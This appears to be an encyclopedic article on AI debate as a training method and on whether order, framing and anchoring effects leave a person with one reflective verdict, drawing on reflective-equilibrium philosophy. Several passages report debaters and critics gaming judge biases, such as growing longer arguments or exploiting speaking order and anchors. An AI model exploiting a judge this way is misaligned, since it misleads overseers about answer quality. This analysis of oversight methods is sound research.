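# Argument order, framing and path dependence in human reflective judgment

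## AI debate and the idea of a reflective verdict

AI debate is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. The judge can be a person or another AI model. The method was designed for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. Some researchers hope it will also work on moral and policy questions, where the winning answer would ideally match the judge's *reflective verdict*, which is the answer a person would give after ideal reflection, with full information, enough time and corrected biases.

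People's moral and policy judgments can change with the order in which they hear the arguments, the wording of the question, and the first number or case they see. If ideal reflection would remove these effects, each person has one reflective verdict on a question, which a debate either finds or misses. If it would not, the same person could reach either of two verdicts after careful thought, depending on what she heard first, and it is hard to say what a debate should aim for.

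### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the rules while working at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
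5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans toward Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. A full treatment would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows a single branch, on the theory that a strong opponent would already have steered toward any branch more damaging to the other side's case.

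The judge in this example changes sides after every statement. Irving and colleagues accept this in the middle of a debate but count it as a failure if the judge is still changing sides at the end, and they suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points to check. Their argument for debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system trained on enough debates can state its answer without a debate.

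*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the same training loop with a human judge. Google DeepMind researchers have since run it with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). One debater solved a mathematics problem, the other criticized the solution, and a weaker judge model voted eight times. Each debater's reward was its share of the votes, minus any penalties for format and length. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw no critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly.

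In AI debate, only the judge has the job of deciding what is true. In the experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers told each debater that its primary objective was to win and did not let it concede.

### Questions without an answer key

Mathematics made a good test because the researchers could check the judge's verdicts against known answers. Most of the evidence for debate comes from subjects where this kind of check is possible. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped weak judges on code and logic problems in three of five model pairings. They left open whether the benefit carries over to areas where no program can check the result.

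Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Policy questions are usually a mixture. Suppose a city council is considering a charge on drivers who enter the centre. Engineers can estimate how much traffic would fall, and doctors can estimate the effect on asthma, but no measurement settles how much cleaner air is worth when people who have to drive to work must pay for it. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, face the same problem when they train a model on moral arguments, because there is no rule-based checker for an ethical justification. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, staged AI debates on 145 moral and opinion questions. They could not report the judge's accuracy because neither they nor the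 debaters had correct answers to compare with.

A council that distrusts one resident's opinion can ask other residents, or ask the same resident a month later, but it will only get more opinions. Some philosophers hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) take no side on this, but observe that even if such facts exist, nobody can yet use them as a training target. That leaves the best available version of people's own judgment as the target.

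Irving and Askell say that people's quick answers fall short because people have cognitive and ethical biases, lack knowledge of the subject, and can only think so hard for so long. So they imagine a person who has had her biases pointed out in a way that helps her avoid them, has access to all the knowledge in the world, and can think for as long as she likes. Training then aims for "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers use for the state in which a person's judgments about cases fit with her general principles.

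Irving and Askell write that it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for actual humans, and they do not expect people to conform to any philosophically consistent notion of values. Moral judgments come from a messy combination of brain areas in which reasoning has a limited role. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. The definition relies on removing errors from a person's judgment. If there is a rational agent inside the shell, removing the errors one by one uncovers what that agent thinks. Otherwise, the result may depend on which errors are removed first.

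They reply that debate can do without the philosophy, since a back-and-forth conversation to convince a judge makes sense even when the judge relies on intuition and emotion. This is a fair point about whether people can run a debate, but it does not help them decide whether the result was good.

They also expect different people to go on disagreeing after ideal reflection. This is a separate problem, and a milder one than a single person having two reflective verdicts, because two residents who disagree about the driving charge after reflection still have one verdict each.

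### Order, framing, anchoring and path dependence

Four terms describe the ways in which her judgment might move, and the driving charge can illustrate all of them.

An *order effect* is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which the same material is presented. At a public meeting, the resident listens in full to a doctor who speaks for the charge and a shopkeeper who speaks against it. Her judgment shows an order effect if she would support the charge when the doctor speaks last and oppose it when the shopkeeper speaks last.

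A *framing effect* is a difference in judgment that comes from describing the same options in different words. The council's leaflet could state that nine in ten households will pay nothing, or that one in ten will have to pay. Both versions describe the same scheme, so if she likes it better after the first than after the second, the wording caused the difference.

*Anchoring* is the pull of an initial number or position on a later estimate or judgment. Suppose an interviewer mentions either £25 or £3 before asking the resident what a fair charge would be, and she names a higher amount after hearing £25. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the initial value can have this pull even when it is irrelevant. Anchoring is closely related to the order effect because the anchor comes first, but it does not require an argument.

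*Path dependence* means that the conclusion a person reaches through reflection depends on the route, including which arguments they meet and when. Suppose the resident spends a year thinking about the charge. In one version of the year, she starts with the doctor, reads about air pollution, and comes to see driving in the centre as a harm to other people. When she later hears about lost trade and long commutes, she thinks stopping the harm justifies them. In another version, she starts with a cleaner who works nights and has no bus home. She comes to see the charge as a question of fairness to people on low pay, and when she reaches the pollution studies, she takes them as a reason to buy more buses. By December she has heard every argument in both versions, can defend her view, and would not be moved by further argument, yet she supports the charge in the first version and opposes it in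 the second.

Evidence of an order effect is not automatically evidence of path dependence. If the resident's leaning at the end of the meeting fades after a night's sleep and some reading, her reflective verdict is unaffected, because the definition already allows her time and information. An hour-long experiment can detect an order effect, but showing path dependence would require following people until they have finished reflecting, or arguing convincingly that more reflection would not bring their views back together.

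### Noise and systematic error

Every judge makes mistakes, and training can survive a good many of them. What matters is the type of mistake. Write the score a judge gives an answer as

*s = v + b + e*

where *v* is the score the answer deserves, *b* is an error that recurs whenever the judge meets the same kind of answer, and *e* is random noise with an average of zero. Averaging *n* independent scores shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred scores cut it to a tenth. The average of *b* is still *b*, however many scores go into it. A system that trains on these scores therefore learns to maximise *v + b*. It will give up some of what the answer deserves whenever it can gain more by way of the judge's bias.

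When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they already remarked that training on human judgments can improve on those judgments only by removing "unsystematic errors". In the mathematics experiment described above, taking eight votes instead of one smoothed out the judge's randomness. But the judge also favoured long texts, and in early runs the critic's attacks grew longer until it was winning on almost every problem. More votes would not have helped, because they all had the same bias. Kenton and colleagues fixed the problem with a word limit. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in AI-written research, training for human approval will likewise concentrate the remaining mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

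A word limit was the right fix because the answer key showed that the judge was getting worse. Without a key, even finding *b* is difficult. Irving's later post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate protocol that would tolerate a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions. A reader asked how anyone could check that fraction by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. This is sensible for a question about asthma rates, but applying it to the driving charge means assuming that more time brings people closer to the right answer, rather than just further along the path they were already on.

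The equation relies on the same assumption. On a question of value, *v* can only be the score the judge would give after ideal reflection. If she has no single reflective verdict, there is no *v*, so we can't say how much of her score is bias. Researchers often stipulate that *v* exists. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds work on the flaws of human judges, and its *Cognitive Science* agenda starts from the premise that every output has a quality that is knowable in theory.

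### What a debater learns from a judge who is sensitive to order

Suppose a judge favours the last speaker, who wins 60% of the time when both cases are equally good. The average reward is then 0.6 for speaking last and 0.4 for speaking first. Repeating the debate a million times would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it. The AI judge that Carro and colleagues used did favour the second speaker when the debaters spoke one after the other.

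Alternating which debater goes first would even out the flat bonus from speaking order, but each debater would still choose which argument to open with, which to hold back until the opponent has no turn left, what figure to mention first and what to call the scheme. Whenever one of these choices raises the rate of winning, training makes it more common, whether or not it gives the judge a better reason. A system defending a £10 driving charge might learn to open with a city that charges £25 and to save the asthma figures for its last statement. It can do this without intending to mislead anyone. Every sentence it produces can also be true, so the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute offers little protection here.

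The opponent could still object that the £25 is irrelevant, and a good judge might then discount it. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendency. Debates would become less biased if judges correct a bias once someone points it out, but debaters would exploit the bias if judges don't.

Whether the judge's leaning is an error depends on what she would conclude after ideal reflection, on which there are three views. On the first, careful reflection leads each person to a single verdict whatever order the arguments came in, so order effects are mistakes that a better procedure can remove. On the second, even ideal reflection can reach different verdicts depending on the path it takes, so for some questions there is no single reflective verdict to aim at. On the third, a verdict should count as a target only if it stays the same when the arguments are reordered, and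 where no verdict does, training should not reward either side as though one had.

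## The view that careful reflection leads to one verdict

People who believe in a single reflective verdict think of order effects as mistakes that careful reflection would correct. A roulette player who has seen red come up five times in a row may bet on black because black seems due. Once someone explains that earlier spins don't affect the next one, he'll usually admit the mistake. His error doesn't show that there are two correct answers about the odds. On this view, if the resident supports the driving charge only because the doctor spoke last, she has also made a mistake, and she would disown it if she noticed it.

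### Reflective equilibrium, step by step

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method behind this view in 1955. He proposed justifying rules of reasoning by testing them against the particular inferences people accept, and testing those inferences against the rules. The roulette player drops his inference about black because it conflicts with rules of probability that explain many other bets he thinks sensible. If a rule conflicted with many inferences he couldn't give up, he would drop the rule instead.

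John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its end point reflective equilibrium. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, stresses that Rawls meant a state a person reaches, though many writers use the term for the technique. She gets there as follows:

1. She collects her *considered judgments*, which are the ones she made when she was well informed, calm and had nothing to gain from the answer. She sets aside any that she made with hesitation.
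2. She looks for general principles that would account for these judgments.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them. Either can give way.
4. She repeats this until they fit together and she knows which principles her judgments follow from.

The equilibrium is *narrow* if she considers only principles close to what she already believes, which mostly makes her existing views more consistent. It is *wide* if she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt, along with the philosophical arguments for each. Her sense of justice may change radically in wide equilibrium, which Rawls thought was the kind that mattered for moral philosophy.

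Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version, defined a narrow equilibrium as a set of considered judgments paired with a set of principles. A wide equilibrium adds the background theories behind the winning arguments, such as a theory of what a person is or how an economy works. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (2010, first published in 1979), Daniels objects that a narrow equilibrium makes it hard to justify a moral theory without giving people's intuitions special authority. The background theories provide an outside check, as long as they have some independent support. Someone who believes a theory only because it fits the judgment she is testing is counting the same conviction twice.

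In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Daniels illustrates one round of adjustment. Suppose a member of a hospital committee is sure it would be wrong to give a scarce treatment to a 30-year-old rather than an 80-year-old because of age. Her principle is that doctors should ignore morally irrelevant traits, and she puts age in the same class as race. She then notices that a rule favouring one race leaves some people worse off than others for their whole lives. But everyone ages, so a rule favouring the young, if the hospital applies it throughout people's lives, gives each person priority at 30 and takes it away at 80. She decides that rationing by race is wrong because it creates inequality between people, and rewrites her principle to say so. The new principle no longer supports her original judgment, so she accepts that rationing by age might be permissible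 under some conditions, a result Daniels calls a moral surprise.

Another round could begin at once, because someone already 80 when the rule starts never had the earlier priority. A wide equilibrium would also require considering rival moral theories and evidence about how such a rule would work in practice.

### Why the order should stop mattering

On the single-verdict view, the committee member should reach the same conclusion whether she thinks about ageing before or after hearing the comparison with race. The fact that everyone ages answers the comparison no matter when she learns it. Two people may disagree because they have heard different parts of the case. Ideal reflection removes that difference, because it continues until both have considered every argument.

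Probability theory models a reasoner whose verdict doesn't depend on the order in which she reads the evidence. Suppose she starts with even odds that the charge will reduce asthma. One study is three times as likely to appear if the charge works as if it doesn't, and an independent second study is half as likely. Her odds end at 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance, whichever study she reads first. A real reader who gives extra weight to the latest study has made an arithmetical mistake.

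The model works because the weight of each study is fixed before she starts reading, which is a reasonable assumption for the asthma question. The view also needs the arguments about how much cleaner air is worth to have fixed weights, and reading all of them does not guarantee that. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that Rawls admitted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection may affect where she ends. He at first seemed to hope that everyone might converge on his theory of justice, but gave this up in *Political Liberalism* (1993) because free people with different experiences will reasonably arrive at different moral outlooks. That change concerns disagreement between people, so it leaves open whether each person has one verdict.

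### Brandt's test and Smith's convergence claim

Richard Brandt thought Rawls was wrong to start with people's moral judgments, because they may come from superstition or upbringing, and making them coherent doesn't make them credible. In 1979 he proposed testing desires instead, using only facts and logic. He considered a desire rational if it survived what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly confronts the desire with the relevant information, pictured as vividly as possible and at the right moments.

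The repetition matters most for stability. At a public meeting the resident hears each speaker once, and the last one is freshest in her mind. In Brandt's procedure she repeatedly pictures the child with asthma and the cleaner without a bus until neither changes what she wants any further, so no fact should benefit for long from having come last. Daniels objects that the same social forces that distort moral judgments also shape desires. This is a serious objection to the procedure's starting point, but it doesn't by itself show that one person could reach two results, since her upbringing is the same whichever fact she pictures first. Other critics doubt that anyone could take in full information this way.

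In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made the bolder claim that all fully rational people would converge in their desires. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) sets out Smith's conditions for full rationality. A fully rational person has every relevant true belief and no false ones, deliberates correctly, is free of depression and apathy, and cares whether her desires are coherent and justified. None of these conditions requires a particular conclusion. Differences in taste don't refute the claim, because Smith treats tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar.

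If Smith was right, the resident has a single reflective verdict. Once fully rational, she would reach it whether she had started with the doctor or the cleaner, and so would everyone else. AI debate needs much less than this, since it would be enough for each judge to reach the same verdict from any starting point, even if different judges disagreed.

Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has settled disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel replies that much of this agreement had other causes. People argued from false beliefs, shared a moral education, deferred to religious authority, or were in no position to object, and some speakers were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. The last cause is a particular concern for debate, because systems trained to win could make judges agree in the same way.

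Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts that his original argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon (after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon). Each studies the other's premises, rejects them for reasons that satisfy him, and reaches equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who judges them by principles that people could justify to one another. Smith could not say which of them reasoned badly without already knowing what is desirable, which the convergence was supposed to establish.

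He now argues for a narrower convergence, based on what it takes to be an ideal agent. All ideal agents would want everyone to be able to pursue their aims, and would want not to interfere with other people's pursuit of theirs. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) also defends two moral principles that people have to weigh against each other. The driving charge would interfere with drivers to help people with asthma. Two versions of the resident could share both desires and still disagree about the charge if they gave the desires different weights.

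### What one debate shows about the others

The single-verdict view has a practical use in AI debate, where the judge sees only one branch of the argument and needs a reason to trust it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell return to the vacation example, in which Alaska's debater loses the exchange about the passport. Alaska's debater could instead have said that Bali is too hot, and Bali's debater could have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alaska's debater could then have answered that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but would still have lost because it is January.

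If Alaska's debater is good at predicting which lines of argument will win, it would have chosen any line better than the passport. Its loss is therefore evidence that the other lines would have lost too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a winning line exists, and that if one does, the debater finds it and wins 90% of the time. After a loss, the chance that one exists falls to about 9%. If the debater finds it only half the time, the chance falls only to 33%. Irving and Askell accept that answers will get worse if debaters predict badly, and they want the two sides to be reasonably well matched.

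All of this is about what would have persuaded the judge. To conclude that Bali is the right answer, we must also assume that her response to a good line of argument matches what she would think if she could examine the whole tree. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with those below it. They call this only an intuition, and say it is unclear which side of the threshold people are on.

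The argument also works only if the judge's preferences stay the same while the debaters talk. "You prefer too hot to too cold" describes a preference she had before the debate began. But a debater arguing for the driving charge might tell the resident that she cares more about children's lungs than about commuting costs. If she had never compared the two, hearing this could make it true. A skilled opponent would try to give her the opposite preference, and the side with the better place in the speaking order might win.

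In that case, a debater's loss would still be good evidence that it had no winning line from its place in the order. It would not show what would have happened if the speakers had been reversed, because every line in the tree has the same order of turns. We can generalize from one debate to all debates only if the order of speakers has little effect on the judge, or if someone has corrected for that effect.

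### The reply to the psychology

In many experiments, people's judgments changed with the order in which they saw the material. Defenders of the single-verdict view reply that such results show how far the participants were from ideal reflection. A typical participant has a few minutes and limited information, and doesn't know that the order is affecting her. Her answer is weak evidence of what she would say without those limits.

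Rawls had already described how the correction might work. In a passage that Mikhail quotes, he says that a person is especially likely to revise a judgment if she finds an explanation for it that undermines her confidence in it, such as "I agreed with the doctor because he spoke last." The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same point about wide reflective equilibrium, where psychology is one of the background theories. A person who knows about order and framing effects can try to compensate for them.

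This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single order effect as proof that there is no reflective verdict. It is less helpful to the resident, who now knows that her judgment is unreliable but not what to replace it with. She can listen to the speakers again in the opposite order, and if she reaches the same view, she has some reason to trust it. If she doesn't, she has to decide how much to correct and in which direction, and she can't calculate that the way the roulette player could calculate the odds.

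The same difficulty arises with training data. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes filtering people's immediate moral reactions for quality, consistency and bias before treating them as considered judgments about how a language model should behave. Developers could remove every rating that flips when the order of presentation changes, but they would then have no ratings for the questions those ratings covered.

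Irving and Askell are encouraged by research on forecasting, in which brief training in probability still improved people's predictions one or two years later. They hope to find or train "superjudges" in a similar way. But forecasters can compare their predictions with what happened. A judge of the driving charge could learn to give the same answer whichever order the arguments came in, and no one could check whether that answer was her reflective verdict.

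### Findings that would count against the reply

If order effects measure distance from the ideal, they should shrink as people get closer to it. More time, better information, relevant expertise and a warning about order effects should each reduce them, and together should bring them close to zero. The view would be hard to defend if the effects stayed the same size, or if they shrank at first and then levelled off despite further reflection. Experiments on professional philosophers are important here because philosophers have more practice at moral reflection than almost anyone.

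A more direct test would randomly assign people to hear the same arguments in one of two orders. Participants would learn about order effects, review the arguments for as long as they liked, and then hear the other group's best case. Random assignment would even out differences in upbringing and outlook like those between Singer and Scanlon. If the groups still favoured different answers, and further argument no longer moved them, the order would be the best explanation, and researchers could conclude this without knowing which answer was right.

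Simulations can give weaker evidence. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual was guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and found that communities still had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. Their result concerns agreement between individuals. A simulation closer to the resident's case would give every individual the same starting beliefs and arguments, and change only the order of the arguments.

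A defender could respond to any of these findings by saying that the people involved were still not ideal. That reply is testable only if defenders say before an experiment how much time, information and warning would be enough. Critics make a similar complaint about wide reflective equilibrium, which Singer called "close to vacuous" because its supporters can answer each objection by adding it to the list of things to reflect on.

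## The view that the verdict depends on the route taken

People who hold this view agree that reflection can remove many of the mistakes in quick judgments, but they deny that removing them always leaves a single verdict. They think the resident could reach opposite verdicts on the driving charge in the two versions of her year, even if she reflected ideally in both.

Much of the case for this view comes from a philosophical dispute over *full-information theories*, such as Brandt's, which hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she fully understood her options. These theories are about a person's own good rather than public policy, but they rest on the same idea as the reflective verdict.

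### One fact, many pictures

Brandt wanted people to picture the relevant facts as vividly as possible. In "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), David Velleman objected that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, with different effects on what she wants.

Suppose the charge would prevent 40 hospital admissions a year in a city of 500,000. The resident could imagine one child fighting for breath, a ward with 40 empty beds, or a crowd of 500,000 in which 40 more people stay well. Each picture is accurate, but the child will probably make her want the charge more than the crowd will. Asking her to imagine the effects vividly doesn't tell her which picture to use, because she could make any of them more vivid. If she used all three, she would still have to decide how long to spend on each and which to leave until last.

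Velleman also pointed out that no human can know everything, so a person's mind would have to change before she could. Many different changes would be enough, and the resulting versions of her might want different things.

Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information matters because a desire based on a false impression is not really a desire for the thing itself. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she can't have. The right picture is therefore the one that gives her the most accurate sense of what the option would be like. This works well for a marriage, which she would live through herself. But the driving charge would affect the child with asthma differently from the cleaner with no bus, and even a perfect picture of both experiences would leave the resident to decide how much each should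 count.

### Experiences that change the person who has them

Sobel objected to full-information theories in 1994 on the grounds that some experiences rule out others. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would need to experience each as a first kiss, but after one, no other kiss could be her first.

She might avoid this by forgetting each experience before the next and remembering them all at the end. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong forum post by gwern summarising Sobel's 1994 paper, distinguishes this "amnesia" version from a "serial" version, in which she remembers as she goes and the earlier experiences affect the later ones. In the amnesia version, she may reach different judgments at different times and need some way to combine them.

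Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995, which doesn't apply to finding someone's favourite ice cream. In the careful test Sobel describes, the taster cleanses her palate between flavours and the experimenter varies the order. The test works because a spoonful leaves her much as she was. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's paper of the same name, contrasts this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life takes a different sort of person to appreciate it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

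Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes the difficulty more briefly as having to occupy conflicting points of view at once to compare the experiences. He thinks this objection succeeds against the usual form of the theory. The resident would face the same difficulty if she tried to learn about the charge by living as the people it affects. A year of cleaning offices at night would change how she saw a later year of caring for a child with asthma, and vice versa. Nobody knows how to remove the first year's influence before the second begins.

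Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objection applies only to *full* information. A theory could instead rely on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Such an adviser is easier to believe in, but the order in which she learns things probably matters more. If the resident can absorb only so much, what she learns early may limit what she can appreciate later.

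Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, which is more than anyone asks of other moral theories. A reader of the post suggests another reply, that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, neither life may be better for her. A theory of well-being can leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads unclassified. This is a sensible defence of the theory, but it concedes that there is no single verdict on the unranked pairs, which is all that a believer in path dependence needs.

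The post also describes a more hopeful reply by Stephen Campbell. His idealized judges compare lives two at a time, as often as they like, and score the results. He expects different judges to rank the lives in roughly the same order. But his judges only report how satisfying each life felt from the inside. They could agree completely about how the cleaner and the child feel and still disagree about whether the council should introduce the charge.

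In Shemmer's own example, a man's fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, and now wants him to convert too. The information also permits him not to convert, so two versions of the man could know exactly the same things and give him opposite advice. Shemmer would allow only advice whose justification someone the man reasonably trusts could see, which would rule out the advice to convert. This restriction helps less with the driving charge, because both versions of the resident could defend their advice with reasons she already takes seriously.

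### One person, two equilibria

Reflective equilibrium seems to offer more guidance than information alone, since it requires a person to make her judgments and principles fit together. But the order in which she reconciles them can affect her verdict too. Smith's two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, started from different premises, whereas the following example involves one person with one set of starting beliefs.

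The resident is drawn to two principles:

- **Harm:** a city may charge people for doing things that damage their neighbours' health.
- **Fairness:** a city may not charge poor people for things they can't avoid doing.

She considers three cases. The first is a fee on coal stoves. Their smoke kills several neighbours every winter, but some poor tenants have no other heating. This fee seems acceptable to her. The second is a fee on old vans. Their fumes give the neighbours sore throats, but some poor tradespeople can't work without a van. This fee seems unacceptable to her. The third is the driving charge, on which she has no view yet. The harm principle permits all three, and the fairness principle forbids them.

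She takes the cases one at a time. When two beliefs conflict, she drops the one that fits fewer of the other beliefs she holds at that point.

| | Stoves before vans | Vans before stoves |
|---|---|---|
| Opening case | She accepts the stove fee. That fits the harm principle, so she drops the fairness principle. | She rejects the van fee. That fits the fairness principle, so she drops the harm principle. |
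| Next case | The van fee seems wrong, but the harm principle permits it and has the stove case behind it. She accepts the van fee. | The stove fee seems right, but the fairness principle forbids it and has the van case behind it. She rejects the stove fee. |
| Driving charge | She supports it. | She opposes it. |

Both results are stable. In each, she holds one principle and three judgments that agree with it. Restoring the other principle would contradict all three judgments, and restoring the intuition she gave up would contradict the principle she kept. The two results are also equally faithful to her starting views, because in each she gave up one principle and one intuition.

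Defenders of a single verdict would say that she went wrong by dropping beliefs before she had seen everything. If she had looked at both intuitions together, she would have found that each principle fitted one and conflicted with the other. That tie would have given her a reason to look for a better principle. One such principle is that a city may charge poor people for something they can't avoid only if the harm is grave. It permits the stove fee and forbids the van fee, and whether it permits the driving charge depends on how bad the asthma is.

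This is a strong reply, but it depends on when she hears of the new principle. If she hears of it after finishing, she will reject it whichever end point she reached. If she started with the stoves, she now accepts the van fee, which the new principle forbids, and if she started with the vans, she now rejects the stove fee, which it permits. In either case her current principle fits all three of her current judgments, so by her own rule she should keep it. To see the merit of the new principle, she would have to give weight to an intuition she no longer holds.

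She could do that by writing down her first reactions and consulting them at the end. But people sometimes give up an intuition because they have understood something, and a rule that always restored it would prevent them from learning. The two views disagree about whether her first reaction to the vans is still evidence after reasoning has led her to give it up.

### Starting in the wrong place

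Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010) that reaching equilibrium does not show that a person took a good route to it. They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He is calm and confident, and he carries out the method without a mistake. The belief can survive this process, leaving him in equilibrium with a view that nobody should think reasonable.

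A defender of reflective equilibrium can require that the starting judgments be reasonable. Kelly and McGrath answer that most of the justification then comes from whatever makes those judgments reasonable, and little from the method. Daniels would add that the background theories in a wide equilibrium could give the man grounds to doubt his belief, but this works only if he accepts some theories that conflict with it.

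Kelly and McGrath's argument is about where reflection starts, so it doesn't show that one person could reach two equilibria. But it does mean that the resident can't use the coherence of her final beliefs to check whether she reached them in a sound way. Her judgments may fit together perfectly a year later even if she began with ones she got from a persuasive speaker at the public meeting.

### Framing effects and unsupported intuitions

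Wording can influence those starting judgments as well. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in "Framing Moral Intuitions" (2008), uses framing effects to argue that people shouldn't rely on moral intuitions alone. By an intuition he means a moral belief that a person holds without inferring it from other beliefs. In outline, the argument runs:

1. If a person forms intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and she ought to know this, she isn't justified in holding them without support from other beliefs.
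2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable.
3. In many circumstances, moral intuitions are subject to framing effects.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, people aren't justified in holding moral intuitions without support from other beliefs.

Premise 1 is a principle about justification. The argument for premise 2 is that rewording a question doesn't change whether an act is wrong, so a person who changes her answer must be mistaken at least once. Premise 3 is the empirical one. Premise 4 is a claim about what people are responsible for knowing, which is plausible only if the evidence for premise 3 is good.

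The best reply is that the argument's force depends on the size of the effects, which premise 2 doesn't specify. Suppose 20 people in 100 would change their answer to a yes-or-no question if the wording changed. If the question has one right answer, those 20 are wrong under one wording and right under the other, so framing accounts for an average of 10 wrong answers in 100 across the two wordings. That error rate is a reason for caution, but people rely on less accurate instruments.

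Premise 2 also fits awkwardly with path dependence, because it assumes there is one right answer that an intuition can fail to match. Someone who thinks the resident has two reflective verdicts on the charge would have to say which one her intuition is an unreliable guide to.

The conclusion requires only support from other beliefs, and defenders of reflective equilibrium can say that their method provides it. The worked example shows how that could fail. The stove case supported the harm principle, which then led her to reject her reaction to the vans. If she accepted the stove fee only because of how a leaflet described it, everything else she believes about these charges also depends on that wording, so her beliefs support one another without being independent.

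### Choosing how to idealize

All of these arguments rely on the assumption that we know what ideal reflection involves. Joe Carlsmith questions this in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021). He is attracted to the view that a person should value what an idealized version of her would value, and asks which version that is.

If a robot's goal were written in a known part of its code, engineers could make the robot more intelligent without changing its goal, and check that part afterwards to make sure. Carlsmith assumes that people have nothing like this. Their desires, habits and principles are a tangle, which the idealizing process is supposed to turn into a set of values. We can't test the process by whether it preserves a person's values, because on this view those values are whatever the process produces.

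David Enoch made a similar point in 2005, using a watch example that Sobel discusses. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Sobel answers that there are still facts to get right about what each option would be like. Carlsmith also finds full information the most compelling candidate, but doubts that it is enough. A person can take in the same information in different orders and perhaps end up with very different values. And when two of her values conflict, no further fact settles which she should prefer.

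His example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might call this brainwashing before reading the book, but afterward she would think it had opened her eyes. What her idealized self values depends on whether her ideal reflection includes the book, and deciding whether to include it is already a judgment about values.

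Carlsmith considers letting the person's present attitudes determine the process. But she may be torn about that as well, or she may favour a process that fixes her beliefs before she has learned much, and she would have no way to criticise the choice. He then considers using her idealized attitudes instead, but this is circular, like using the best voting system to count a vote on which voting system is best. Requiring that she approve of the process afterwards doesn't help much, since successful brainwashing would also leave her approving. There is also no obvious place to stop, since if ten copies of her thinking for a thousand years is good, a hundred copies thinking for longer seems better.

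The rules of an AI debate raise the same problem on a small scale. Someone has to set the number of turns, who opens, and how long the judge may think. If different rules would lead the same judge to different verdicts on the driving charge, whoever sets the rules partly decides the verdict.

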